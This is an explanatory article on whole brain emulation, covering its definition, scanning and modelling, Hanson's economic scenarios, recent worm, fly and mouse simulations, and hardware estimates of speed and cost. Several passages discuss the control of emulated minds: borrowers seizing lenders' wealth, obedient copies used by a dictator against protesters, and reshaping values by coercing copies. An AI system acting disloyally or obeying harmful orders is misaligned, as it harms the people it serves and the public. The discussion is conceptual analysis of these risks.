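# Whole brain emulation and its implications for economic change and control

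## What a whole brain emulation is and what the scenarios assume

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but the idea has a sizeable literature. Neuroscientists and engineers study how to build an emulation, while economists, philosophers and others ask how a successful one would affect wages, growth and power, since it would be a skilled worker in the form of a computer file. Older writing calls the process "uploading" and the result an "upload".

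Whole brain emulation appeared in novels before technical discussion of it began in the late 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in the book *Mind Children* (1988), which describes a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with software piece by piece. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) extrapolated from the retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take about 10 trillion computer instructions per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. Merkle (1989), in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, judged that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, examined the economics of workers who can copy themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew on an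 Oxford workshop to write a roadmap of the technology and left the social questions aside. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended the economic argument to describe a whole society of emulations, which he calls "ems". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the technology again and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

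### Emulation and simulation

Many people use the two words interchangeably, but the literature needs them apart. Sandberg and Bostrom took "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that imitates another program or machine by reproducing its low-level operations. A simulation has only to match what comes out of a system. An emulation has to match the inner workings that produce it. They put this in symbols. Let a system have a state x, which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and let its outputs O depend on the state by a rule g:

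x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs, whatever internal rule it follows. It emulates the other if both follow the same internal rule, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

No brain could be emulated if the emulation had to do exactly what the original does. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then behaves as the original might have, and the original itself might not behave the same way on a second run.

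Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and could write new entries in the author's style, expressing the same opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none, because it would contain the structure in which the brain stored memories.

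A longer diary would still not contain enough information to specify a person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the brain with a recording of everything a person experiences and does in a lifetime. The brain has at least 10^14 connection strengths, spread over a matrix of 10^22 possible connections, while the recording comes to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. These figures are rough, but they make it plausible that a great many different brains could have produced the same record. This also matters economically, because part of a worker's job is handling situations that no record of the past covers.

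Models can reproduce a brain's inner workings in more or less detail, and researchers have to choose how much to require. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the speed of the events the model captures. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They also set a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation", and count any model below it as a simulation. A model that meets this standard may still be inaccurate, so its accuracy has to be measured separately against a living brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, gives a simpler list of requirements, which consists of a connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them), some of the non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, realistic neural activity, and plasticity,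 meaning the changes in connections by which a brain learns. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Making an emulation would take three steps. The first is to scan the brain's structure. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Participants in the Oxford workshop thought a human emulation would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom found little hope for a non-destructive method. In magnetic resonance imaging, for instance, the drift of water molecules through living tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, which is more than a thousand times too coarse. The first human emulation would therefore almost certainly come from someone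 who had died, or who had agreed to die in the process.

The next step is to build the model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part responds to its neighbours. The resulting model lists the parts and gives equations for how each one changes over time.

This is probably the weakest step at present, because an image of dead tissue shows which neurons connect but much less about how they behave. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat recording living brains as a separate capability, because recordings supply values that the images lack and can be used to test the finished model. But they expect recordings that cover a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron to remain extremely hard to obtain. They propose learning how function follows from structure in worms,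 fish and flies, then applying the results to bigger brains. Nobody can yet do this reliably, although models of the fly's brain already reproduce some circuits for feeding and grooming.

The last step is to run the model, which needs a body. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, the brain model sends motor signals to a simulated body in a virtual world, or to a robot, and receives sensations back. People deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, and Hanson expected an upload without any connection to the world to go mad. He thought the body could be crude at first, and that rough fingers and eyes or ears would be enough for an emulation that wrote novels or did mathematics.

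### Porting a program that nobody understands

Hanson argues that people could copy a mind without knowing how minds work. He compares this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new machine or a new language. Programmers who port a program need to understand the language it was written in, but they don't need to know why the program does what it does. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of synapses and cells, and the program is the person. Designing artificial intelligence is more like writing a new program from scratch, which Hanson thought might turn out to be harder. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly argue that an emulator needs a database of low-level facts and the local rules by which brain states change, and could run correctly even if its builders had no idea how it produced intelligence.

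Emulating a brain is somewhat harder than the comparison suggests, because a programming language has a manual, whereas neuroscientists have to discover the brain's rules and decide which details belong to them. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that this takes some understanding of function. Emulation also depends on what they call scale separation, which means that there is a level of detail below which the finer events stop mattering to the larger ones. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce a chip's logic without modelling its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack one, so a model that leaves out the small swirls gets the large ones wrong. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, emulation is impossible. Most of the workshop's participants expected the cut-off to lie between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside the cells.

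If porting a brain to a computer works, the emulation is a file and a running process. Its owner, or the emulation itself, can do with it what people do with other software.

- **Copying.** A machine reads out the emulation's state and writes it into a second machine. At that moment two identical minds exist, and from then on they diverge. The copy needs no childhood and no training. All the copies that descend from one scanned person form a copy family, which Hanson calls a clan.
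- **Saved states.** A stored snapshot serves as a backup after an accident, or as the starting point for a fresh copy. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time. Cheap snapshots also make short-lived copies practical, which do one task and then end or retire.
- **Change of speed.** On faster hardware an emulation lives through more subjective time, meaning time as it passes for the emulation. At a speed factor of 1,000, an hour on the wall clock gives it a thousand hours, or about six weeks.
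- **Transmission.** An emulation can travel as data over an ordinary communication line. So can a stolen one, and Hanson warned that the loss of a single copy to pirates might end in millions of enslaved ones.

Most scenarios rule out redesign because emulation would let engineers copy a mind without understanding it, and they would then not know how to improve it. Programmers hesitate to change old code that works for a similar reason. Hanson allows a limited set of useful "tweaks" but no deeper reorganisation. In his 1994 account, merging two copies or splitting off part of a mind to work alone would mark the end of the upload era, and he found it particularly hard to predict what would follow.

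The scenarios assume that emulations stay psychologically human, so the economics and psychology of human beings may still apply to them. Under a proposal on Econlib (2016), researchers would instead run copies of the best minds through rapid artificial evolution, find out what makes them intelligent and what makes them human, and remove the human part, leaving tools with no goals of their own. Anyone who could do that would have little need for emulations of people.

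### Five assumptions

The scenarios assume that emulations are feasible, can run faster than people, can replace human labour, stay loyal to someone, and keep humane values. Any one of these assumptions could fail while the others held.

Besides scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's case for feasibility assumes that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour, that scientists can understand the smallest parts they model, that a machine large enough to run the whole emulation is practical, and that most of the body can be left out of it.

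A feasible emulation might still be slow. In Hanson's book, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so more speed can be bought. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if computing power is the scarce resource, early emulations would probably run slower than people and struggle to deal with the physical world in real time.

For labour, the scenarios assume that an emulation could do a person's job. Hanson argues that copying would then drive wages down. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success, one of which is an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. They treat whether it would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, as further questions. The economic argument can leave these open, because an employer pays for the work and the displaced worker loses the job whatever the answers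 are.

The argument about labour, however, depends on an assumption about artificial intelligence. Hanson's book assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, so demand for emulated workers will last. That guess about which technology would mature first looks much less plausible now than it did in 2016.

Loyalty means readiness to serve a particular person, firm or state, whatever that party's aims. Even a peaceful market needs some loyalty or a substitute for it. In the 1994 scenario, investors lend emulations the money for their hardware, and Hanson asks what would stop the borrowers from keeping the money and seizing everything else. He relies more on social ties than on devotion, arguing that groups that live, work and trade with the rest of society seldom revolt. He thought it especially unwise to treat emulations as property.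 A ruler who meant to govern through an army of copies would need much firmer loyalty than such ties provide.

Loyalty is also different from alignment, which means having values and behaviour that are good for people in general. Suppose a dictator orders a thousand copies of a devoted emulated police officer to arrest the organisers of a peaceful protest, and they immediately set about it. The copies are loyal but badly misaligned. An emulation of another officer who warned the organisers would be much better aligned, despite being disloyal. Evidence that emulations would obey therefore doesn't show that they would be safe for everyone else, and a method of control that worked perfectly could make matters worse.

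Some people hope that emulations would keep humane values, since they would start with a human being's. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the motives for the research, because AI whose architecture mirrors the brain's might be easier to align with human values. Schons came to the field largely for that reason but is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing.

Hanson had already given a different reason for doubt. If lenders prefer to finance copies of the few capable people who will work hardest for the least pay, those people's outlook soon becomes the common one, even if no single emulation changes its mind. Individual minds might change as well. Someone with an emulation's saved state could try drugs, pressure or torture on one copy after another, each started from that state, until one had the values the experimenter wanted. Hanson did not advocate this and suspected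 that the natural variety of human values would make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

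## Experiments with simulated nervous systems and how fast they ran

Researchers have run computer models of nervous systems, ranging from part of a worm's nervous system to a network with as many neurons as a human brain. None of these models meets the minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, and none copies a person, so they are only indirect evidence about emulated workers. They are still relevant to two assumptions behind the scenarios, that a model with a brain's wiring will behave as the brain does and that computers can run it faster than a biological brain.

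### A worm that crawls towards food

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but they still have no complete working model of the animal. One of the most detailed attempts is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the model divides each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric current in and out of a cell. The simulated body has 96 muscles. Food stimulates the sensory neurons, the motor neurons drive the muscles, and the worm's movement changes what it senses next. The simulated worm zigzags towards the food much as a real one does. When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the worm had trouble moving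 forward.

BAAIWorm simulates 136 of the 302 neurons in the worm's nervous system, so it falls well short of a whole-brain model. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026), which describes a robot controller built around BAAIWorm's brain, lists 15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons and 80 motor neurons. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a notice from the team's own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, incorrectly gives the model's size as 302 neurons.

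Ma's team checked their models of single cells against electrical measurements for five neurons and extended the results to the rest by type. They adjusted the connection strengths until the simulated neurons rose and fell together as neurons do in recordings of living worms. The match with the recordings is therefore largely built in, and it is weak evidence that the model would get anything else right. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accordingly treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not as a digital twin of the worm. The simulated body runs in real time, at 30 frames per second. Zanichelli and colleagues give no speed for the brain.

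### The fruit fly's connectome and the models that use it

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, turned it into a working model with colleagues in the same year. Every neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a very simple kind of model cell that has no branches. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, give its equations:

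dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g)/τ_m,  dg/dt = −g/τ_g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value and g is the input from other neurons. The voltage leaks back towards rest with a time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ_g of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage climbs 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds a fixed weight w to the g of each neuron that receives it. The weight is larger if the two neurons share more synapses, and negative if the sending neuron inhibits its targets.

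All the neurons in the model have the same constants, so whatever it gets right must come mostly from the wiring. When researchers stimulate the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spreads to the neurons that control feeding, and experiments have confirmed the model's predictions about feeding, as Ye notes in *FPGAFly* (2026). The wiring therefore seems to hold much of the information needed for short paths from a taste to a movement. Behaviour that depends on hunger or past experience is harder to simulate because the model includes neither.

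On an ordinary computer the model takes 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the sugar experiment. Wang and colleagues ran it on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are "neuromorphic", meaning that their circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons. The chips simulated the same second in 54 milliseconds, about 19 times real-time speed. With time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1, they needed only 12 milliseconds, about 80 times real-time speed. But the sugar excites only about 0.3% of the fly's neurons, and the chips do very little work for silent ones. When the researchers made the whole brain fire at random, the chips barely kept up with real time at 5 spikes per second per neuron, and at 40 they took 5.8 seconds for each simulated second.

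On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in the United States, Google and others published a larger connectome, covering the complete central nervous system of a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, more neurons than any earlier brain map. Unlike the 2024 connectome, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

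A model of a fly's brain alone leaves out the nerve cord, which contains much of what moves the legs. Another team had published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord in June, and used it to estimate how strongly each neuron influences the others. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson explains that most actions probably come from local loops, in which a body part's sensory neurons drive that part's own muscles. The thinking regions of the brain connect only weakly to these loops.

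Ye ran the male connectome in October 2026 on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The model has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, with all the synapses between the same two cells merged into one connection. Ye fed images of handwritten digits into its visual neurons and trained a separate program to guess the digit from the activity of 554 other neurons. The program was right 87% of the time. The chip took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, so it ran 1.15 times as fast as real time. Bright images slowed it by making more neurons fire, and a continuous white screen brought it just below real time.

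### The dispute over Eon's fly

In early March 2026 a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The chief executive soon seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and presents the fly as a combination of existing models.

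Eon joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published model of the fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Virtual sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then calculates how the activity spreads. The software reads a few output neurons, most of which carry commands from the brain to the body in a living fly. Two of them set the direction, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate how real flies walk, turn the commands into leg movements. Eon's team took these controllers from NeuroMechFly and modified them slightly.

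Eon Systems acknowledges the limits of this method. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the model uses only a handful. The team chose by hand how much a neuron's firing should affect movements, such as turning speed. The simulated fly has a visual system, but what it sees has little effect on what it does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

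The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejected the claim of an upload in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that the body model can already walk and groom, so even a random signal could produce something that looks like a fly. The surroundings are also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. In the video, Shiu's model switches the behaviours on and off, but the glowing neurons next to the fly come from an unconnected model of the visual system, which other researchers had trained on a task and which does not copy any particular fly.

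Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for later uploading, called the video misleading. He thinks the main thing missing is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which may take decades to complete. In a real upload of a fly, more than 100,000 neurons would behave as they do in the living animal during the same activity.

The parties also use different neuron counts. Carboncopies Foundation gives 125,000, probably from the summary of Shiu's paper, which gives "more than 125,000". Eon gives about 140,000, and Wang and colleagues counted 138,000 in their copy of the model. The higher figure of about 140,000 is the right one for the 2024 connectome, and 166,000 applies only to the male fly with its nerve cord.

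The critics are right that this was not an upload, and Eon's own list of limits supports them. The connectome does affect the simulated fly's behavior, because activity in the brain model determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats. But Eon's post reports no run with a scrambled or random network in place of the connectome, so nobody can tell how much the real wiring contributed. This is a practical concern because neuroscientists have since made a simulated fly walk realistically using a worm's connectome as its brain, by training a network to translate between the connectome and the fly's body.

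### A mouse cortex and a network the size of a human brain

The largest detailed simulation so far is of a mouse's cortex. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced that they had run it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with almost 159,000 nodes. The model has more than 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions, and it represents each neuron as a tree of several hundred compartments. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation and is another of Zanichelli's co-authors, told GeekWire that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. Simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time.

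The team built the network from databases of cell types and of the connections between brain regions, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex. The model is therefore not a copy of any individual mouse, although the institute's announcement calls it a "virtual copy". Arkhipov said that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. He also warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model complete or accurate.

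*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu et al., 2024) describes a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, running on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at about 1/120 of real time, so a simulated minute took two hours. The network does not contain any person's memories or skills. Wang and colleagues point out that models of this size have to be highly abstract, partly for speed and partly because researchers have no good connectome to work from. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells have been fully checked.

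### Small circuits that run faster than life

The fastest runs used much smaller networks. Many simulated the same "cortical microcircuit", a 2014 model of all the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how engineers competed to speed it up. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports the first run in real time, on SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small, low-power processors. By 2023, a cluster of 35 FPGAs was running the circuit 20 times faster than real time.

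Analogue hardware can go much faster. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, used BrainScaleS-1, a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across on which small electric circuits act as neurons. The voltage in each circuit changes as a neuron's would, but about 10,000 times faster, rather than being calculated step by step. The researchers had to shrink the microcircuit to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses to fit it on the wafer, and then ran more than a year of its activity in 53 minutes. Short runs gain much less, because changing the inputs and running ten seconds of activity takes about ten seconds, nearly all of it spent setting up the machine.

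These speeds are less relevant to emulation than they look. The microcircuit's wiring is random within statistical rules, and Senk and colleagues mention that researchers could replace the individual connection strengths with averages without changing the measures of correlated activity used to check a run. Some of the fast runs use this kind of regularity to save memory. An emulation could not, because a person's memories and skills are supposed to be stored in the individual strengths.

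### The runs compared

| Model | Neurons | Wiring and detail | Hardware | Speed factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Worm connectome, many compartments per neuron | Not reported | 1 for the body, brain not reported | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fly brain | 138,000 | Connectome, simple neurons | Ordinary computer | 0.07 to 0.23 | Wang and colleagues |
| Fly brain | 138,000 | Connectome, simple neurons | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.17 to 19 (up to 80 with coarse time steps) | Wang and colleagues |
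| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Connectome, simple neurons | 1 FPGA | 1.15 on average, 0.85 at worst | Ye |
| Eon's embodied fly | About 140,000 | Connectome, simple neurons, body model | Not reported | Not reported | Eon Systems |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000 | Statistical wiring, simple neurons | 35 FPGAs | 20 | Senk and colleagues |
| Reduced microcircuit | 7,712 | Statistical wiring, analogue neurons | 1 wafer | 10,000 | Schmidt and colleagues |
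| Mouse cortex | Over 9 million | Wiring from databases, hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku supercomputer | 0.03 | GeekWire |
| Human-scale network | 86 billion | No connectome, simple neurons | About 14,000 graphics processors | 0.008 | Lu and colleagues |

Simulated circuits are not limited to biological speed. Electronic parts switch far faster than neurons, and small networks of simple neurons already run much faster than their biological counterparts. But the circuit that ran at 20 times biological speed has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain, and the one that ran at 10,000 times has less than a tenth as many neurons as the first. Larger networks have to run on many machines, which then spend their time waiting for one another. Senk and colleagues give the example of a simulation at 100 times biological speed, where a computer has one microsecond to finish a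 time step of 0.1 milliseconds. A message between two machines takes between half a microsecond and five microseconds, depending on the age of the networking hardware. They nevertheless think special hardware could reach 100 times biological speed for the microcircuit. The table contains no evidence that a network the size of a human brain could do the same.

The table also can't show that a simulated human mind would work at all, fast or slow. The fly models have an animal's real wiring but very simple neurons, the mouse cortex has detailed neurons but wiring pieced together from databases, and the human-scale network has neither real wiring nor detailed neurons. How fast a network runs depends on its size, its detail and how often its neurons fire, so the simulation of 86 billion neurons would have taken just as long if they had produced only noise at the same rate.

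### Plasticity, the missing part

Plasticity takes several forms. If one neuron repeatedly fires just before another, the connection from the first to the second tends to get stronger, and if it fires just after, the connection tends to weaken. Over longer periods, neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. The fly and mouse models and the microcircuits in the table include none of these changes.

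In Shiu's equations, a spike adds the weight w to another neuron's input, and w never changes. If experimenters gave the model fly a certain smell together with sugar a hundred times, its voltages and inputs would respond and then fade each time. The smell alone would then have the same effect as it had at the start, whereas a living fly would have learned to expect sugar. A network with loops can hold information for a while as circulating activity, but the information is lost once the activity dies down. A human emulation with fixed connections might know everything the original person knew, yet be unable to remember a new colleague the next morning, which would make it a poor employee in most jobs.

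Some of these models may seem to learn because researchers attach trainable parts to them. Ye's chip recognises digits, but only the program that reads the fly's neurons was trained. In the robot controller that uses BAAIWorm's brain, one trained network turns camera images into currents for the sensory neurons and another turns the motor neurons' voltages into movements, but the worm's own connections do not change.

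Adding plasticity would also slow many of these runs. Wang and colleagues fitted the fly's brain onto 12 chips by letting connections of equal strength share one entry in memory, which works only if the strengths never change. Sharing cut the maximum number of separate inputs stored for a neuron from 10,356 to 165. Senk and colleagues expect longer run times once the microcircuit can learn, and write that plasticity in larger models is not yet feasible. The analogue wafer may be an exception, because its synapse circuits can change strength as they run. Schmidt and colleagues expect its lead over ordinary computers to grow when a model includes plasticity, though they have not tested this on the microcircuit.

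Computing power is probably a smaller problem than finding the rules by which connections change. A connectome records the connections at a single moment and does not show these rules. To find them, researchers have to watch living brains learn, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings in every species are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life. Their minimum standard for an emulation requires full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections. Researchers have made some progress on small circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish, also from September 2026, that combined a connectome of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict its own sensations.

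### How to tell whether a model is faithful

How accurate a simulation looks depends on the measure used. To fit the male fly simulation onto a single chip, Ye stored each neuron's state less precisely. Only about 42% of the spikes then exactly matched those of the more precise version. Yet the activity of the whole population had a correlation above 0.99 with the original, and the program gave the same answer for all 10,000 test digits. Real brains are noisy too, so requiring exact spikes is probably too strict. But nobody knows how much such inaccuracy a person's memory or character could survive.

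Some researchers test whether a model can predict neural activity. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google researchers and others published in 2025, uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of a larval zebrafish. A model receives a stretch of the recording and forecasts what the neurons do next. The score is objective, but a model can score well without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. Those networks contain no connectome, so they may fail in situations that the recordings don't cover. Predicting even 180 steps ahead would require data from about 8,400 worms.

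Another proposal is to test behaviour. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues suggested an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to cope with the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. They meant it mainly as a goal for artificial intelligence. It has a weakness as a test of emulation because, as Eon's fly showed, a well-trained body can make up for a bad brain. The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants tests of whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as the living animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

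A stricter test of a model is to disturb it and the brain in the same way and compare the results. Researchers have done the biological half for the worm by activating neurons with light and measuring how others responded, across more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A model based only on the wiring would get those cases wrong.

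All of these tests need good recordings of the living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's neurons, and most are too slow to capture single spikes. Until recently, the recordings and the connectomes came from different animals. Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same zebrafish, so researchers will be able to build a model from one fish's brain and test it against that brain's recorded activity.

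## Engineering estimates of the speed and cost of a human emulation

No human emulation exists yet, so estimates of its speed and running cost come from calculations about brains and hardware. Two such estimates differ widely. Hanson holds that cost is roughly proportional to speed from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. Binder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that an emulation on present AI chips could run at no more than about 5 times human speed, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour.

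Binder's memo appeared on the forum LessWrong under the username djbinder. The account's career details match those of Damon Binder. AI Frontiers' profile *Damon Binder* describes him as a physicist by training who is now a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, helped write the memo. Binder says the ideas are his, and he edited the main text heavily, but Claude wrote most of the appendices. The detailed hardware calculation is in one of those appendices, and some of its figures are inconsistent with each other.

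### Why Hanson expects speed to be for sale

Hanson argues that an emulation can run faster without making each subjective hour more expensive, because the brain's billions of slow parts work at the same time. Suppose each processor simulates a thousand neurons in turn. To double the emulation's speed, its owner can rent twice as many processors and give each one 500 neurons. The hourly bill doubles, but the emulation does twice as much thinking in that hour, so a subjective hour costs the same. The owner can keep dividing the work until every neuron has its own processor.

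In the "Scales" chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares neurons with electronics to estimate the upper limit on an emulation's speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of these switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible because quite complex programs can run in 10,000 cycles, but he adds that costly energy or cooling would lower the limit.

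Above the limit, Hanson expects each extra 1% of speed to cost more than 1%. In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses* he guesses that this premium becomes infinite at perhaps a billion times human speed. An emulation might run faster for a short time at little extra cost if its hardware can absorb the extra heat. For longer periods, it might move to a faster machine.

These estimates concern what physics allows. The figure of 10,000 cycles is illustrative rather than measured, and a very fast switch in a laboratory is still far from a computer that could emulate a brain.

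### From synapses to chips

Binder begins with a model whose computing needs Zanichelli and colleagues had worked out. It divides each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into five electrically connected compartments. Each of the 170 trillion synapses grows weaker or stronger for a short while after use. The computer updates everything once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second, and each update of a synapse takes about 8 operations:

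170 × 10^12 synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 updates ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

The neurons add only about 2% to this. Binder measures hardware in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that can perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on this kind of work. (Its advertised speed is much higher, but applies to dense matrix multiplication, which AI models rely on and brain models can't use.) The arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 chips.

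Some corrections raise the estimate. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would take 400,000 to a million chips. Adding long-term plasticity, which the model leaves out, would roughly double the computing and memory required.

Other corrections reduce the estimate much more. Neurons in the cortex fire only 1 to 5 times a second, so more than 99.9% of synapse updates happen when there is no spike to process. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the synapse needs about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 per second. At one spike a second, this reduces the computation for synapses by a factor of 800. But the neurons still need an update at every step, and chips lose time passing spikes around, so Binder expects the whole simulation to gain a factor of only 10 to 50. Storing numbers less precisely gains another factor of two. The requirement then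 falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second.

Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because the machine has to hold the state of every synapse even while the synapse is silent. Binder estimates that this takes 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much would take about 37,000 to 63,000 chips. Binder's own estimate is lower, at 10,000 to 40,000 chips with a central figure of 20,000, because all but the top of that range assumes that engineers can delete the weakest synapses and shrink the data to one or two petabytes. Nobody has tested such deletion on a detailed brain model, and some of a person's memories may depend on those synapses. Without the deletion, 40,000 chips is closer to the right figure than 20,000.

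### The ceiling on speed

The simulation has to proceed in order. All the chips must finish one step of 0.1 milliseconds and exchange results before any of them can start the next. At a speed factor of N, the machine has this long for each step:

100/N microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each chip looks after about 4.3 million neurons. A neuron needs about 345 operations per step, and at reduced precision the chip performs about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second. Its neurons therefore take

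4.3 × 10^6 × 345 / (1.3 × 10^14) ≈ 11 microseconds

At 5 times human speed, the machine has 20 microseconds per step. The neurons require 11 of these, which leaves 9 for delivering spikes and exchanging messages. At 10 times human speed, it has 10 microseconds per step, less than the neurons alone require. Even if everything else took no time, this machine could not go much above 9 times human speed.

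Even five times human speed looks too high on the memo's own figures. Whenever a neuron fires, the chips have to read and rewrite the data for every synapse that the spike reaches. At one spike per neuron per second, this traffic comes to about 11 petabytes a second at human speed and 54 at five times human speed. In ideal conditions, 20,000 H100s could move about 60 petabytes a second, but Binder expects such scattered reading to achieve only 10% to 30% of that. The resulting 6 to 18 petabytes a second is roughly enough for human speed. Deleting weak synapses would reduce the traffic, but not by enough to reach five times human speed. The appendix checks this traffic only at human speed and concludes that it no longer matters.

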